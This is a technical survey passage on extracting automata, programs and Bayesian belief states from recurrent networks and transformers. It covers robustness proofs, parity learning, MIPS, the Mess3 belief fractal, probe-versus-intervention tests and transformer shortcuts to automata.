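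If the observer divides the same wheel into three regions instead of two, the record has three runs of nearly equal length. The language is now context-sensitive, a higher class still, although the wheel has not changed. Kolen concludes that a physical system has no computational class of its own, and that when researchers find a finite automaton in a network, the automaton results from how they divided up the network's states.

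The clock-hand network shows this on a small scale. Cutting one unit gave two states, cutting both gave three, and much finer cells could give up to 360. But the argument about the wheel is weaker against a network that recognises a language, because the wheel's observer chooses what counts as an output, while a trained network has a fixed rule for accepting strings. Once the outputs are fixed, Kolen's definition of a state determines a single smallest machine, though it may have infinitely many states. L* uses that definition, separating two strings only when some continuation leads to different outputs. Weiss and colleagues use cells to look for counterexamples, so a poor choice of cells can make L* stop too early but can't add states that the network's outputs don't justify.

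The objection still applies to the choice of a finite automaton. Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can process. A method that always extracts a finite automaton will extract one from these networks too.

Some researchers responded by changing the network. Das and Mozer, for example, built one that sorts its hidden vectors into discrete states during training. Kolen also accepts that the objection may not matter to an engineer who wants only the automaton.

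### Networks that tolerate noise

Mike Casey published the best-known theoretical reply in 1996. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026), he proved that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden vectors to correspond to the language's automaton.

Robustness makes the difference because it forces a gap between the hidden vectors of different states. Suppose a network gives the right answer on every string even when noise moves its hidden vector by up to some distance e at each step. Then the vectors of any two strings that lead to different states of the smallest automaton must be more than e apart. If they were closer, noise could turn the first vector into the second, and the network would continue as if it had read the second string. It would then give the wrong answer for some continuation.

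Any cell less than e across therefore contains vectors from only one state. This means the method of Omlin and Giles, which explores from a single vector in each cell, gives the right automaton for strings of every length. Observers who choose different cells get the same automaton after merging redundant states, as long as the cells are small enough.

This answers Kolen's objection for robust networks. The chaotic three-unit network isn't robust, because a tiny disturbance eventually changes its outputs. The clock-hand network isn't robust either, and wouldn't be even if its turns were exactly 120°, because nothing corrects the hand's position after a small error. A robust network has to correct such errors, for example by moving nearby vectors towards a common point.

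It is hard to know whether a trained network is robust. The proof assumes that noise never causes a mistake on any string, which no finite set of tests can establish. Finding a good automaton is some evidence of robustness, but a perfect one could be extracted even from the clock-hand network.

### Why passing the check proves nothing

Weiss and colleagues warn that their program can accept an automaton that isn't equivalent to the network, as happens with the clock-hand network. With both units cut, the cells give the same three-state automaton as L*, so the comparison finds no difference, even though the network gets 63 zeros wrong. The check follows one vector from each cell and assumes the others behave the same way. A proof would have to cover every vector in the cell or produce a list of hidden vectors that no symbol leads out of.

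Sampling has a different weakness, which is that it misses mistakes that occur only on strings longer than those sampled. For the Tomita languages, Weiss and colleagues found that L* worked even when random strings were the only source of counterexamples. In the clock-hand network, however, 75 random strings of 1,000 symbols would probably reveal a mistake, but strings shorter than 60 symbols never would, however many were tried. No fixed length is always enough. If the hand turned by 119.99°, the network would be right on every string of up to 5,999 symbols and wrong on some longer ones.

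The problem also arises with transformers. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples (2024)*, which applies L* to transformers, describes equivalence queries to a neural network as generally intractable.

### Extraction since 2025

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) adapts state merging to networks that read real numbers rather than symbols. The method labels each transition with an interval, such as "any number from 0 to 10". The extracted automata agreed with the networks on all the test sequences for versions of the Tomita languages that replace one symbol with numbers from 0 to 10 and the other with negative numbers down to −10. The researcher has to choose the intervals in advance, but the method can sometimes detect that they are too coarse. This happens if the network treats two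 sequences differently even though their numbers fall in the same intervals in the same order.

Their results on the original Tomita languages also show the limits of a perfect agreement score. The network for Tomita 6 was 99.89% accurate, and its three-state automaton agreed with it on 100% of test strings. If that automaton is the correct one for the language, as its size suggests, those test strings can't have included any that the network gets wrong.

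Ginn and colleagues used real, irregular language data instead of invented languages. They extracted transducers, which are automata that write symbols as well as read them, for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". During training they added a penalty that limits how much each step can magnify a difference between two hidden vectors, which directly counters the behaviour Kolen described. They then clustered the hidden vectors and split any cluster whose members made different transitions on the same symbol.

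For Tajik, the extracted transducer got 93.8% of unseen word forms right, the same as a hand-built one, which can take an expert about 40 hours to write. For Akan it got 97.5%, compared with 100% for the hand-built one, but for Tagalog it got only 38.3%, compared with 77.8%. These scores measure how often the transducer produces the correct word form, not how often it agrees with the network. Ginn and colleagues wanted a good transducer and used the network as a step towards one, which is the engineering use that Kolen did not object to.

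In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extract automata that can also store a few of the numbers they have read. One example tracks share prices and stores the latest low, the latest high and the previous price to recognise a rising trend. Their program can decide exactly whether any small change to a sequence would change the automaton's answer, even if the changed sequence has a different length. If it finds such a change, it runs the network on the altered sequence to check whether the network's answer changes too. If it finds none, this proves that no such change would alter the automaton's answer, but for the network Hong and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee, which holds for sequences from the same source as those they sampled.

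## Parity of a bit stream: when a list of states covers every length

An extracted automaton can match a network on every tested string and still differ from it on longer ones. A proof for every length therefore needs a finite list of hidden vectors where every input symbol takes each vector to one on the list. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) tracked the hidden vectors of a small recurrent network during training and found that they formed what looks like such a list.

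The network reads a stream of bits and, after each bit, outputs 0 if the number of 1s so far is even and 1 if it is odd. An automaton for this task needs two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 switches it. On the stream 1, 0, 1, 1, the automaton moves to "odd", stays there, returns to "even" and ends in "odd".

The network had 100 ReLU units and trained on all 2,046 bit strings of 1 to 10 bits. It then solved the task for strings of up to 10,000 bits.

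### A tree that folds up

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. Each training string's final hidden vector became a state, and strings that led to the same vector shared a state. At first the automaton had only a few states, with random outputs, because the small initial weights left the vectors very close together. It then grew into a complete tree of 2,047 states, one for each string, including the empty string. The tree fits the training data but has no rule for an eleventh bit.

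When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led to an existing state, and the tree became a finite machine with loops. The errors on long strings then disappeared suddenly, at all tested lengths at once.

Van Rossem and Saxe checked whether the vectors only seemed to merge because all of them were shrinking towards one another. They found that the average distance between vectors grew throughout training.

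The finished machine had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard procedure for removing redundant states, reduced it to the two states of the parity automaton, even and odd.

### Why states merge

The explanation depends on continuity, meaning that nearby hidden vectors get similar outputs. Suppose two strings should have the same output and their vectors are close together, but the network's output is correct for only one of them. Moving the other string's vector towards the correct one's improves its output, so gradient descent (the training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss) may move the two vectors closer together.

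Van Rossem and Saxe turn this into a simplified mathematical model of one pair of strings. In the model, the pair merges only if both strings should give the same output after every continuation in the training data, and if

N × G^(n−m) > C.

N is the number of continuations, and n is the length of the shortest one, which is 0 here because stopping immediately counts as a continuation. The shorter string in the pair has length m. G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between two vectors. It is below 1 when the initial weights are small, so the distance shrinks. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design.

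The condition is easier to meet for long strings. If G is 0.1, two strings of three bits have 255 continuations in the training data, and the left-hand side is 255 × 10³. Two strings of nine bits have only three continuations, but the left-hand side is 3 × 10⁹. Short strings may therefore keep separate states that the task doesn't need, which helps explain why the finished machine was so large.

All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment agreed on every future output, as the model requires. This is weaker evidence than so many pairs would normally provide, because a network that fits the parity training data could hardly have failed the test. If an even string had merged with an odd one, the network would have given both almost the same output and got one of them wrong.

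Van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. All the networks learned their training strings. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the networks kept the tree and did no better than chance on strings of 100 bits. Past a sharp boundary, they got all 30 test strings of that length right. Mergers also began only above a certain string length. Since C is unknown, the model predicts the direction of these effects but not where the boundaries are.

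The model doesn't immediately explain why the tree forms first. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that vectors for longer strings move faster because the network applies the same weights more times to produce them. Two vectors that will eventually merge can then move apart for a while. This temporary separation was indeed more common in pairs whose strings differed more in length.

Similar patterns appeared for randomly generated automata with up to seven states. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, however, the attention patterns split and then merged, but the hidden vectors showed no clear merging. Transformers also lack the repeated step that lets a recurrent network return to an earlier state.

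### The proof

Suppose a finite list of hidden vectors includes the starting vector, and we have checked that reading a 0 or a 1 from any vector on the list leads exactly to a vector on the list. Then the network's hidden vector is on the list after a string of any length. It starts on the list, and if it is there after n bits, it is also there after n + 1, because we checked both transitions from every vector on the list.

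To prove that the network computes parity, we label each vector even or odd and check four things:

- The starting vector is even.
- Every 0 keeps the label.
- Every 1 changes it.
- Every vector gives the right output for its label.

A list of K vectors has only 2K transitions and K outputs to check.

A hand-built network with two ReLU units, p and q, passes all these checks. Both units start at 0, and when the bit s arrives they become:

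- new p = ReLU(p + q − s)
- new q = ReLU(s − p − q)

The network outputs 1 when p + q is greater than ½. It can reach only three vectors.

| (p, q) | After a 0 | After a 1 | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | Even |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | Odd |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | Odd |

Six transitions therefore determine what this network does with infinitely many strings. The list also shows part of the mechanism. The network has two "odd" states, depending on whether the last bit was a 1 or a 0. Minimising the automaton would hide this difference.

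### When vectors are only nearly equal

The proof requires exact equality, but van Rossem and Saxe count two vectors as the same state if the distance between them is less than 0.01 times the standard deviation of the hidden vectors. The number of states depends on this tolerance, as it would on any other way of dividing up the hidden vectors.

A small change to the hand-built network can make it fail on long strings without changing the states and transitions that the extraction method finds. Suppose training had left both formulas multiplying p + q by 1.0001 instead of 1. For strings of up to 10 bits, p + q stays within about 0.0009 of its correct value of 0 or 1. The tolerance would be at least 0.004, so the extraction method would find the same three states and six transitions. But after the network reads a 1, each 0 that follows increases p + q by 0.01%. After 4,054 zeros, p + q is almost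 1.5, and another 1 then brings it down to just over ½ instead of 0. As a result, the network outputs "odd" even though it has read two 1s.

This network is right on every string of up to 4,055 bits. Testing it on random strings of 10,000 bits would almost certainly miss the fault, because the error builds up only over very long runs of 0s. Van Rossem and Saxe's tests are good evidence that their network doesn't drift on typical strings, but some of the roughly 10^3010 strings of 10,000 bits are very unusual.

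Whether small differences matter depends on how much the network shrinks or amplifies them. Let e be the largest gap the tolerance allows at each step, and let L be the most by which one step can multiply an existing gap. If the current gap between the network's vector and the automaton's state is d, the next gap is at most Ld + e. Starting from zero, the gap never exceeds 2e when L is ½, can grow by e at every step when L is 1, and can pass 1 after seven steps when L is 2 and e is 0.01.

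A network that computes parity can't shrink every difference, because that would gradually erase the information about whether the first bit was a 0 or a 1. It could shrink small differences around each state while keeping the states apart, as a noise-tolerant network does.

One could turn this into a proof by replacing each vector on the list with a small region around it. One would then check that each symbol moves every region entirely into a region on the list, and that the output is right throughout each region. There are finitely many such checks, each covering a single step of the network, and formal verifiers can attempt them. Van Rossem and Saxe did not do this or bound how fast small differences grow. Their automaton is a good explanation of how the network came to generalise, but it doesn't prove that the network is right at every length.

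### How long the training strings must be

The machine below is right on every string of up to two bits but wrong on the string 100, so it does not compute parity. Van Rossem and Saxe state that an automaton that fits the training data must be the right one if the data include all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. Parity's automaton has two states, so the machine is a counterexample.

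| State | Output | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0 | A | B |
| B | 1 | C | A |
| C | 1 | A | A |

The condition fails because the learned automaton can have more states than the task's. Two-bit strings reach state C but don't test the transitions out of it.

The standard bound is that if two automata with m and n states differ on any string, they differ on one of length at most m + n − 2. Sorting all m + n states by output gives at least two groups, unless all the outputs are the same. The first round then splits these groups by the states' outputs after one more symbol, the second by their outputs after two, and so on. If a round creates no new group, no later round will. There can't be more than m + n groups, so the splitting ends after at most m + n − 2 rounds. For parity and the three-state machine, the bound is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, which is the length of the string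 100.

If an automaton has at most ten states and fits all the training strings of up to 10 bits, the bound guarantees that it computes parity. The 2,047-state tree shows why the limit on size matters. Hopcroft's algorithm reduced the finished machine to the parity automaton, which proves that the machine computes parity, but the network may not follow the machine exactly.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, use the case where both automata have at most c states, for which strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough. Their guarantee is for a learner that always chooses the smallest automaton consistent with the data, which gradient descent does not do. They also prove that no computable formula gives a sufficient length for context-free grammars.

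### From a state table to a program

A table of states shows which state comes next but not what the states mean. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tried to supply the meaning automatically. Its method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), turns a recurrent network into a finite-state machine and then into a short Python program.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the network's behaviour nearly unchanged, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. Finally, it looks for bits or integers in the hidden vectors, then for formulas that connect them.

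MIPS finds integers with a component called an integer autoencoder. In a one-dimensional example from Michaud and colleagues, the hidden values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values can be written as 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS replaces each value with its integer, from which it can reconstruct the original.

One of the MIPS tasks is to add the last two numbers in a list. The network's hidden vectors have two entries and form a slanted grid. The latest number moves the vector in one direction, the previous number moves it in another, and older numbers have no effect. MIPS assigns each grid point a pair of integers, a and b, and makes a table of how they change with each new number x.

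Symbolic regression then searches for formulas that reproduce the table. Here the relationships are linear, so MIPS can fit the coefficients and round them to whole numbers. The preprint, in which Michaud and colleagues print the generated programs, gives this result:

- new a = x − b + 99
- new b = 99 − x
- output = new a

The program starts with a = 0 and b = 99. If it reads 5, a becomes 5 and b becomes 94. If it then reads 3, a becomes 3 − 94 + 99 = 8, which is the right sum. So b stores 99 minus the latest number, and a stores the answer.

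MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The results depended heavily on the kind of formula it needed to find.

| Type of formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean (logic on bits) | 15 | 10 |
| Other integer formulas | 27 | 5 |
| Not expected to work | 2 | 0 |

These figures make the networks look better than they were, because Michaud and colleagues left out any task that a network couldn't learn perfectly. They describe two main reasons for failure. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong integers in the table, so no simple formula fit every entry, though a person could often still see the rule. Other networks, such as the one trained to find the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuous values that don't form a grid. The search for nonlinear integer formulas also stopped at six symbols, so it couldn't find longer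 ones.

The parity program stores one bit and replaces it with the XOR of that bit and each new input bit, so it adds little to the two-state table. A program adds much more for the sum of two numbers, because if the inputs ran from 0 to 99, two short update formulas would replace a state table with 10,000 states and a million transitions.

The program can also cover cases that the table can't. For a running total, MIPS found a formula that works for any total, although no finite automaton can track every possible total. The network may deviate from the formula on long lists.

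Programs are easier to prove correct than networks. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify a program that adds binary numbers. Their code requires both inputs to have exactly 10 bits, although they describe the proof as covering any binary numbers. There are only about a million pairs of 10-bit numbers, so a computer could have run the program on all of them.

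The program starts at the lowest digit and stores only a carry of 0 or 1. At each position it adds the carry to the two new digits, writes the last digit of the result and passes on the new carry. If the written digits and the carry represent the correct sum before a step, they still do after it. This argument is similar to the closure proof. It proves that the program can add numbers of any length, but the evidence that the network does the same still comes from test samples.

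Michaud and colleagues suggested extending MIPS to transformers and automating the proofs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* has since pursued a similar aim with a different method, using a solver to check circuits against short programs.

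## A hidden Markov process: belief states inside a transformer

Researchers can look for an automaton's states in a recurrent network's hidden vector, because that vector must summarise the past. A transformer has no single vector that must do this, so researchers need a hypothesis about what its activations represent before they can match them to a formal model.

If a known random process generates a sequence, we can use probability theory to work out what an ideal predictor of the next symbol would keep track of. We can then hypothesize that a transformer predicting the sequence keeps track of the same thing, and look for it in the network.

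### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process that moves between states and emits a symbol at each step. The probabilities of its next move depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

The main example is Mess3, a process with three hidden states (1, 2 and 3) and three symbols (A, B and C). Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a version that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits a symbol. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. In the same way, state 2 is most likely to emit B and state 3 is most likely to emit C.

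The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. To update it, the observer first accounts for the chance that the hidden state has changed. The observer then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each state's probability by the chance that the state would emit the observed symbol, and dividing by the total so that the three probabilities add up to 1. The table shows this for the sequence A, B, A, starting from equal probabilities.

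| Symbol | After allowing for a move | Times the chance of the symbol | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.283, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 |
| B | 0.773, 0.114, 0.114 | 0.058, 0.097, 0.009 | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 |
| A | 0.352, 0.554, 0.094 | 0.299, 0.042, 0.007 | 0.860, 0.119, 0.020 |

After A and B, the observer thinks state 2 is the most likely, but there is still a 0.355 probability that the process is in state 1 and emitted an unusual symbol. The second A makes state 1 the most likely again. The order of the symbols also matters, since B followed by A would give state 1 a probability of 0.593 instead of 0.355.

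If two histories lead to the same belief, any given future has the same probability after either history, so the belief functions as an automaton's state.

### The set of reachable beliefs

A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. Each symbol moves every point by a fixed rule. One can therefore start at the centre, apply every symbol, and repeat this from each new point, just as one explores the hidden vectors of a recurrent network.

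For some processes, this exploration ends. The Random–Random–XOR process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR, and the observer doesn't know at first where in the cycle the process is. The observer can reach only 36 beliefs, and each new bit leads from one of them to another, so the beliefs form a finite automaton.

With Mess3, the exploration never ends. The rule for each symbol maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner. Each copy contains three smaller copies, one for each possible previous symbol, and so on without limit. This nesting makes the set of beliefs a fractal, which no finite automaton can track exactly.

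A computer can still calculate the belief for any sequence. There are 88,572 sequences of 1 to 10 symbols, and researchers can plot the beliefs for all of them before training a network, so they have a specific shape to look for.

### Finding the fractal in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with vectors of 64 values to predict the next symbol of Mess3, using a context of up to 10 symbols. They recorded the final layer's vector, a, for every possible input and used linear regression to find the matrix W and constants c that made Wa + c as close as possible to the correct belief. The resulting values of Wa + c reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical error was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

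A regression with 64 input variables might reproduce the fractal by overfitting, so Shai and colleagues ran controls. They fitted the map on a random 20% of the inputs and found a similar error on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. They also applied the method at earlier stages of training and saw the fractal emerge gradually.

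These controls don't rule out that the map recovers only the network's next-symbol probabilities. In Mess3, the probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × the belief in state 1, and the same formula holds for the other two symbols and their states. A linear map that recovers the probabilities can therefore also recover the beliefs.

Random–Random–XOR is a better test because many of its beliefs give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues decoded beliefs from a second transformer and found that the distances between them closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Distances between next-bit probabilities matched much less well (R² = 0.31). So this network distinguished between histories that give the same probabilities for the next bit but can give different probabilities for later bits.

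However, no single layer of the second transformer contained the full set of beliefs, so the linear map worked only when it read all the layers together. Shai and colleagues suggest that the final layer needs only enough information for the next prediction, so the network can discard the other distinctions before then. They also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require the linear representation that training produced.

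All of this is evidence that the beliefs can be decoded from the activations. The claim that the network uses those beliefs to make its predictions is stronger, and the claim that it updates them by Bayes' rule is separate from both. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the updating.

### Decodable beliefs and used beliefs

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether the original Mess3 transformer uses the beliefs that a linear map finds in its activations. They changed the activations so that the map would output a chosen belief, then compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with the ones that belief implies. They compared three ways of choosing which activation directions to change.

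| Method | Error in decoding beliefs | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions chosen by their effect on the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression, the method Shai and colleagues used, decoded the beliefs about 40 times more accurately than the penalised version. But changing the activations along the directions it found had almost no effect on the network's output, and the error after intervention was about 110 times larger than with the penalised version.

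The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently, the weight on each direction is

covariance with the belief / (variance of the direction + penalty).

Suppose a direction has a variance of 0.00000001 and a covariance with the belief of 0.000001. Ordinary regression has no penalty, so it gives this direction a weight of 100. A penalty of 0.0001 cuts the weight to about 0.01. The unpenalised map can therefore read the belief from tiny variations in the activations that the network does not use.

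Testing the map on new inputs might not reveal this. Emneby and colleagues fitted their maps on every sequence of up to eight symbols, so the tiny correlations are real features of the activations, not sampling accidents. Nobody has established where they come from.

The other two rows of the table are good evidence that this network uses the beliefs, since moving along the right directions changed its predictions almost exactly as it should. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by its results under intervention, which gave the penalised method some advantage. They also intervened at the network's final normalisation step, when little remained except to calculate the output. The results therefore show that the beliefs affect the next prediction, but not that the network uses them to form later beliefs.

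*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar test on transformers trained to predict interacting agents. The researchers replaced the network's representation of a belief with one from a different sequence and checked whether the predictions changed to match that sequence. They also tried mixtures of the two beliefs, and concluded that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs rather than memorised particular cases.

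### How attention changes the update

Bayes' rule calculates each belief from the previous one, but an attention layer processes all positions at once, so it cannot use its result at one position to compute the next. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what a single layer could do instead and looked for it in transformers trained on different versions of Mess3.

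In their account, attention starts from equal probabilities and adds a separate correction for each symbol:

constrained belief = start + sum of (1 − 3x)ⁿ × (belief after that symbol alone − start).

Here x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, and n is the number of steps since the symbol appeared. Older symbols count for less because the process has had more time to move.

In one version of the process, x is 0.15 and each state emits its favoured symbol with probability 0.6. After A and then B, the formula gives the three states probabilities of 0.347, 0.527 and 0.127, while Bayes' rule gives 0.316, 0.513 and 0.171. After four As, the formula gives state 1 a probability of 0.872, compared with 0.808 from Bayes' rule. A second A is weaker evidence to an observer who already expects state 1, but the formula calculates the correction for each symbol without taking the other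 symbols into account.

The trained networks matched this account in detail. Attention to earlier symbols fell by a factor of about 1 − 3x per step, almost regardless of the symbol. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that was visibly different from the Bayesian one. The feedforward layer then stretched and compressed it into roughly the Bayesian shape. The formula fit best when states emitted their favoured symbol with probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Piotrowski and colleagues could not fully describe the feedforward layer's computation.

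Their best evidence comes from a predicted failure. When x is greater than ⅓, the process is more likely to move to any particular other state than to stay, and 1 − 3x is negative. A symbol's correction should then change sign with every step. A single attention head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative, but two heads with opposite effects can. As predicted, the networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

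So these networks compute nearly the right beliefs without updating them one symbol at a time. A formal model that lists the Bayesian beliefs and their transitions describes the final activations correctly but is wrong about the steps that produce them. The analysis covers one layer of attention, and networks with many layers may combine symbols in other ways.

### Markovian Circuit Tracing

One could also look for the hidden states themselves, which would give a much simpler model than a fractal of beliefs. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested when this works. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and a revised version has since replaced its experiments and main results.

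X trained 15 two-layer transformers, five on each of three versions of an HMM with four hidden states and six symbols. The versions had the same transition probabilities, but the symbols revealed the hidden state clearly in the "easy" version, less clearly in the "medium" one and hardly at all in the "hard" one. For example, state 1 emitted its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version and 24% in the hard one. All 15 networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as an exact Bayesian predictor.

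The method sorts each network's activations into four clusters and matches every cluster to a hidden state, using sequences for which the states are known. On new sequences, it then counts how often the activations move from one cluster to another and compares these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. It also has two tests that use interventions:

- State forcing replaces an activation with the centre of a cluster. The network's output should then match the symbol probabilities of the corresponding hidden state.
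- Swapping replaces an activation with one from another sequence. The output should change little if both activations belong to the same cluster, and more if they don't.

All the figures in the table are KL divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another and are 0 for a perfect match.

| Test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
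| Transitions, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transitions, shuffled clusters | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Output before forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Output after forcing the right state | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Output after forcing a wrong state | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |
| Extra change from a different-cluster swap | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |

In the easy version, the recovered transitions are not evidence that the network learned anything. They are far better than shuffled ones, but an untrained network with random weights gives transitions that are about as good. The symbols in this version are such good clues to the hidden state that even random processing of them leaves useful clusters. The interventions do show that the trained network's output depends on which cluster an activation is in.

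The medium version gives stronger evidence of learning. The trained networks did better than the untrained ones in all five runs. Forcing the right state also brought the output closer to its target, while forcing a wrong one did not. But the trained network's error of 0.221 is still closer to the untrained network's 0.271 than to zero.

In the hard version, the four-state model fails. The recovered transitions are no better than random ones, and forcing one state rather than another makes almost no difference. The networks still predict well, so the failure doesn't show that they lack useful information. Even an exact Bayesian observer could identify the current hidden state only 38% of the time. An ideal predictor would rarely be nearly certain of any state, so there is no reason to expect four separate clusters.

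Abdullah X also used linear maps to decode the beliefs, and got R² between 0.78 and 0.93. Again, untrained networks did about as well, and so did a map given only the last four symbols. Shai and colleagues saw the fractal emerge during training, so untrained networks don't always do as well as trained ones, but a good fit means little until someone has compared it with an untrained network's.

These tests examined one layer and forced states at only one position. The method also requires knowing the number of hidden states in advance. A second set of transition probabilities gave the same pattern of success in the easier versions and failure in the hard one.

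### Matching an automaton without stepping through its states

In an HMM, the observer is uncertain about the state, whereas in a finite automaton the symbols determine it exactly. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can still give all the right outputs without going through the automaton's states in order.

A 10-layer transformer can't apply a transition rule 100 times at one step per layer. But each symbol can be treated as a function that changes one state into another, and these functions can be combined without knowing the starting state. In the parity task, a 1 means "flip" and a 0 means "keep". For the stream 1, 0, 1, 1, one layer can combine the first pair into "flip" and the second pair into "keep". The next layer combines these into "flip", so a stream that starts even ends odd. Each layer doubles the number of symbols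 covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 symbols.

Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate any finite automaton in this way, using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with sequence length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention adds up the 1s and the feedforward part computes whether the total is odd.

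They also trained transformers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. But on parity, accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of 1s or made the sequences longer, while an LSTM remained perfectly accurate. The transformers did worst on totals that had been rare in training, which suggests that they were counting. 100 fair coin flips rarely produce more than 65 heads, so a network that counts gets little training on whether a total like 80 is odd. A two-state automaton avoids this problem because it never stores the total.

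The closure proof for recurrent networks has no direct equivalent here because a count can grow without limit, so no finite list can cover every value. Liu and colleagues made transformers generalise like recurrent networks by training them to write down each state before calculating the next, using attention that favours recent symbols.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside language models to see which method they use to track state. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. Some models were pretrained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights. Tracking five objects is a good test case because one can translate any finite automaton into a problem of this kind.

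A probe (a small model trained to read the current order from the activations) could handle sequences whose length grew roughly exponentially with layer depth, as expected if the model combines neighbouring rearrangements in groups. If the model simulated the rearrangements one at a time, that length would grow by only one step per layer. Li and colleagues also changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations for part of the sequence at one layer, to see which parts still affected the answer. The results again fit grouping and gave no sign of step-by-step simulation.

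Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and knowing which rules out half of the possible orders. Some of the models first worked out whether the number was even or odd, then used grouping to choose among the remaining orders. In some cases, changing only the order of the training data changed whether a model learned to do this.

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond that. Those that used grouping alone generally handled longer sequences. The same automaton describes both kinds on the lengths they can handle, but it doesn't predict the length at which either will fail or how the two differ internally. Li and colleagues caution that their tests rule out some algorithms but don't prove that a model carries out exactly one of the others.

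### Models trained on ordinary text

All these experiments depend on knowing the process that generates the data, and nobody knows it for ordinary text. Shai and colleagues point out that an HMM could generate any text if it were allowed infinitely many states, but knowing this doesn't let anyone calculate the correct beliefs. Even for a board game, the beliefs would need more dimensions than a transformer's vectors have, so the network would have to compress them in some unknown way.

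One way round this is to give a model trained on ordinary text a known process in its prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs, without further training. Late in the sequences, linear maps could decode the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layers. Replacing the decoded belief with an unrelated one made the models' predictions much worse, while inserting the correct belief left them nearly as good as before. This is evidence that the models use the beliefs on these prompts.

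The result doesn't hold for every model. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which a linear map also fit the beliefs well in OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model. But interventions failed completely, even when the researchers replaced the whole activation vector at the chosen point.

Long strings of random letters are also very unlike normal writing. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) proposes a more realistic test. One language model writes ordinary text while the researchers steer it among eight hidden settings, following a Markov process they choose. They can then check whether another model tracks the hidden setting, but the text's other features still come from an unknown process.

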